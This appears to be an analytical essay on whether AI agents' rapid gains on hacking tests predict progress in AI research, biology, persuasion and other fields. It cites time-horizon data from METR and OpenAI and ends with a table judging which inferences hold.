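Sceptics of transfer argue that practice matters more than general ability. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* holds that most skills take practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise them. Simulation can't replace that data if nobody knows what success looks like. On this view, an agent could become superb at hacking after millions of attempts on practice machines and still be poor at running a hospital, because it has never had to deal with problems such as a shortage of nurses.

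### Conditions that hacking has and other fields lack

AI agents need more than skill to have real consequences. The table rates six fields on four conditions that help agents have effects in hacking. These ratings are based on judgement rather than measurement.

| Field | Can a program check success? | Are retries cheap? | Does it avoid physical work? | Can it go ahead without consent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
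| Hacking | Mostly, though not whether stolen data are valuable | Yes, until someone notices | Yes | Yes, for criminals |
| Software engineering | Partly, since tests can't show whether people want the product | Yes | Yes | No, someone has to accept and use it |
| AI research | Partly, since a program can score an experiment but not its importance | Sometimes, but large experiments are expensive | Yes | Largely, inside the company |
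| Biology | Sometimes, but results often need laboratory work | Rarely | Only in computer analysis | No for medicines, and weapons still require materials |
| Persuasion | Partly, by asking people or counting donations | Yes with new people, less with the same person | Yes | No, the other person must keep listening |
| Robotics | Partly, with sensors or in simulation | In simulation, but real failures can break things | No | Usually not, the owner must agree |

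Automatic checking mainly affects how quickly agents gain a skill. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam expects the fastest progress where machines can generate unlimited practice, check nearly every answer and work without waiting for people or the physical world. Most of hacking fits that description, as do formal mathematics and parts of programming. Persuasion fits less well, because training would require people, or accurate simulations of them, to test whether an argument worked.

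Consent matters more for how soon a skill has effects. A criminal can use a hacking agent immediately, without the victim's consent, but an equally good agent for scheduling surgeons has no effect until a hospital adopts it.

But companies can consent quickly if they expect to gain, as they did with coding agents. So the fact that hackers don't need consent is a better reason to expect early *harm* from hacking than to expect hacking to be where AI first has any effect.

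Physical steps are harder to remove. A better agent might plan laboratory work well enough to avoid wasted attempts, but cells would still need time to grow.

Hacking can also affect progress in other fields through the precautions it prompts. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted research on its Astra model because early evidence suggested the model might have critical hacking capabilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the computing assigned to Astra's reinforcement learning fell by a further 59.2% in the following week. Other models' share rose enough to offset about 85% of the fall. A restriction aimed at one model's hacking skill may therefore delay that model in every field, while freeing computing for other models.

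### Research tasks where the forecast fails

If progress in hacking carries over easily to other fields, agents should soon be able to complete long AI research tasks too. AI research is a useful test because it is digital and AI companies want to automate it.

OpenAI examined tasks that its researchers gave to coding agents between January and July 2026, using AI to judge whether the agents succeeded. Naam points out that even on tasks that would have taken a person less than 15 minutes, agents succeeded without intervention only 86% of the time. He estimates that, over the whole period, the success rate fell to 80% for tasks that would take a person roughly 15 minutes, and says that July's results were similar to the average. Over the same months, hacking agents went from failing to finish AISI's simulated company network to finishing it repeatedly.

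OpenAI says that success rates generally rose from January to July. This is compatible with Naam's reading, because agents can improve on long tasks without changing the 80% horizon, the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time. For example, success on four-hour tasks could rise from 30% to 50% while the horizon stayed the same. Researchers may also have given agents harder work as they came to trust them, which would hide some progress. More than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed at least one intervention.

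Naam compares the 15 minutes with a benchmark horizon of about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is 16 times longer. The four-hour figure is extrapolated from the model's general capability score. METR's horizons also reflect how long a task takes someone new to a project, and specialists who know the work may be up to ten times faster. Dividing four hours by ten gives 24 minutes, so the different definitions could account for most of the gap, though they would not explain slow growth.

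Newer data weaken the claim that progress stopped. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that OpenAI's horizon grew between June and October, though far more slowly than forecasts had implied. After adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, Naam estimates a horizon of about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Both are still far below the horizons that agents reach on hacking tests.

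METR has used less tidy tasks to look for the same weakness. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's list of ways its original tasks differed from real work. Programs could score every task, none involved other agents, and few penalised mistakes or required careful use of a limited resource. Many hacking tests differ from real work in the same ways.

In November 2026, METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that needed judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.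 Human graders can apply standards that a program can't, so high scores on automatically checked tasks are a poor guide to how well models do work that needs judgement.

Agents may nevertheless speed up research a great deal without doing much of it alone. In another November study, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR thinks AI probably caused most of the acceleration, as Zvi explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's estimate relies on Anthropic's internal measure of capability, and Anthropic redacted some of the key evidence. Naam cites economists who attribute much of the acceleration to higher spending.

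By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Agents can save a lot of time by doing thousands of supervised 15-minute tasks, even if none can finish a month-long project. How autonomously AI can hack is therefore a poor guide to how much it affects research, where its effect may grow large while people still direct the work.

Research could also catch up suddenly. In Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where models could not add reliably in 2023 but produced a claimed solution to a famous open problem in 2026. The analogy is stronger for improvements that a quick experiment can confirm than for deciding which expensive experiment is worth running.

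### Which inferences hold

Progress in hacking can most safely be used to predict progress in similar work and the direction of progress. Predictions about when AI will advance in other fields, how good its judgement will be there or how much harm it will cause depend on conditions that hacking tests don't measure.

| Inference from progress in hacking | Verdict | Result that would overturn the verdict |
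|---|---|---|
| A general model that is much better at hacking is probably better at other digital tasks that programs can check | Sound | Several new models improve sharply on private hacking tests but not on private programming or mathematics tests |
| Horizons in programming will also keep doubling within months | Fairly sound in the short term | Hacking horizons keep doubling for a year while programming horizons barely grow |
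| An agent that can finish a ten-hour hacking task can do ten hours of any other work | Unsound | Expert-graded tests find similar horizons in most fields |
| Better hacking brings better research judgement | Weak | Models trained further on security alone also design evaluations that researchers find useful |
| Harm from hacking agents means that harm from biological misuse is near | Weak | In repeated trials, models that are better at hacking also give novices much more help with laboratory work |
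| Agents will have large effects elsewhere as soon as they have the skill | Weak | Hospitals, factories and public agencies hand over whole jobs within months of agents passing realistic tests |

AISI could check several of these inferences at once, because it already tests models on hacking, biology, chemistry, persuasion and software. If it published every model's results in all these fields, using the same token budget for each and human graders where programs can't judge the work, outsiders could see whether gains in hacking come earlier than gains elsewhere or at the same time.
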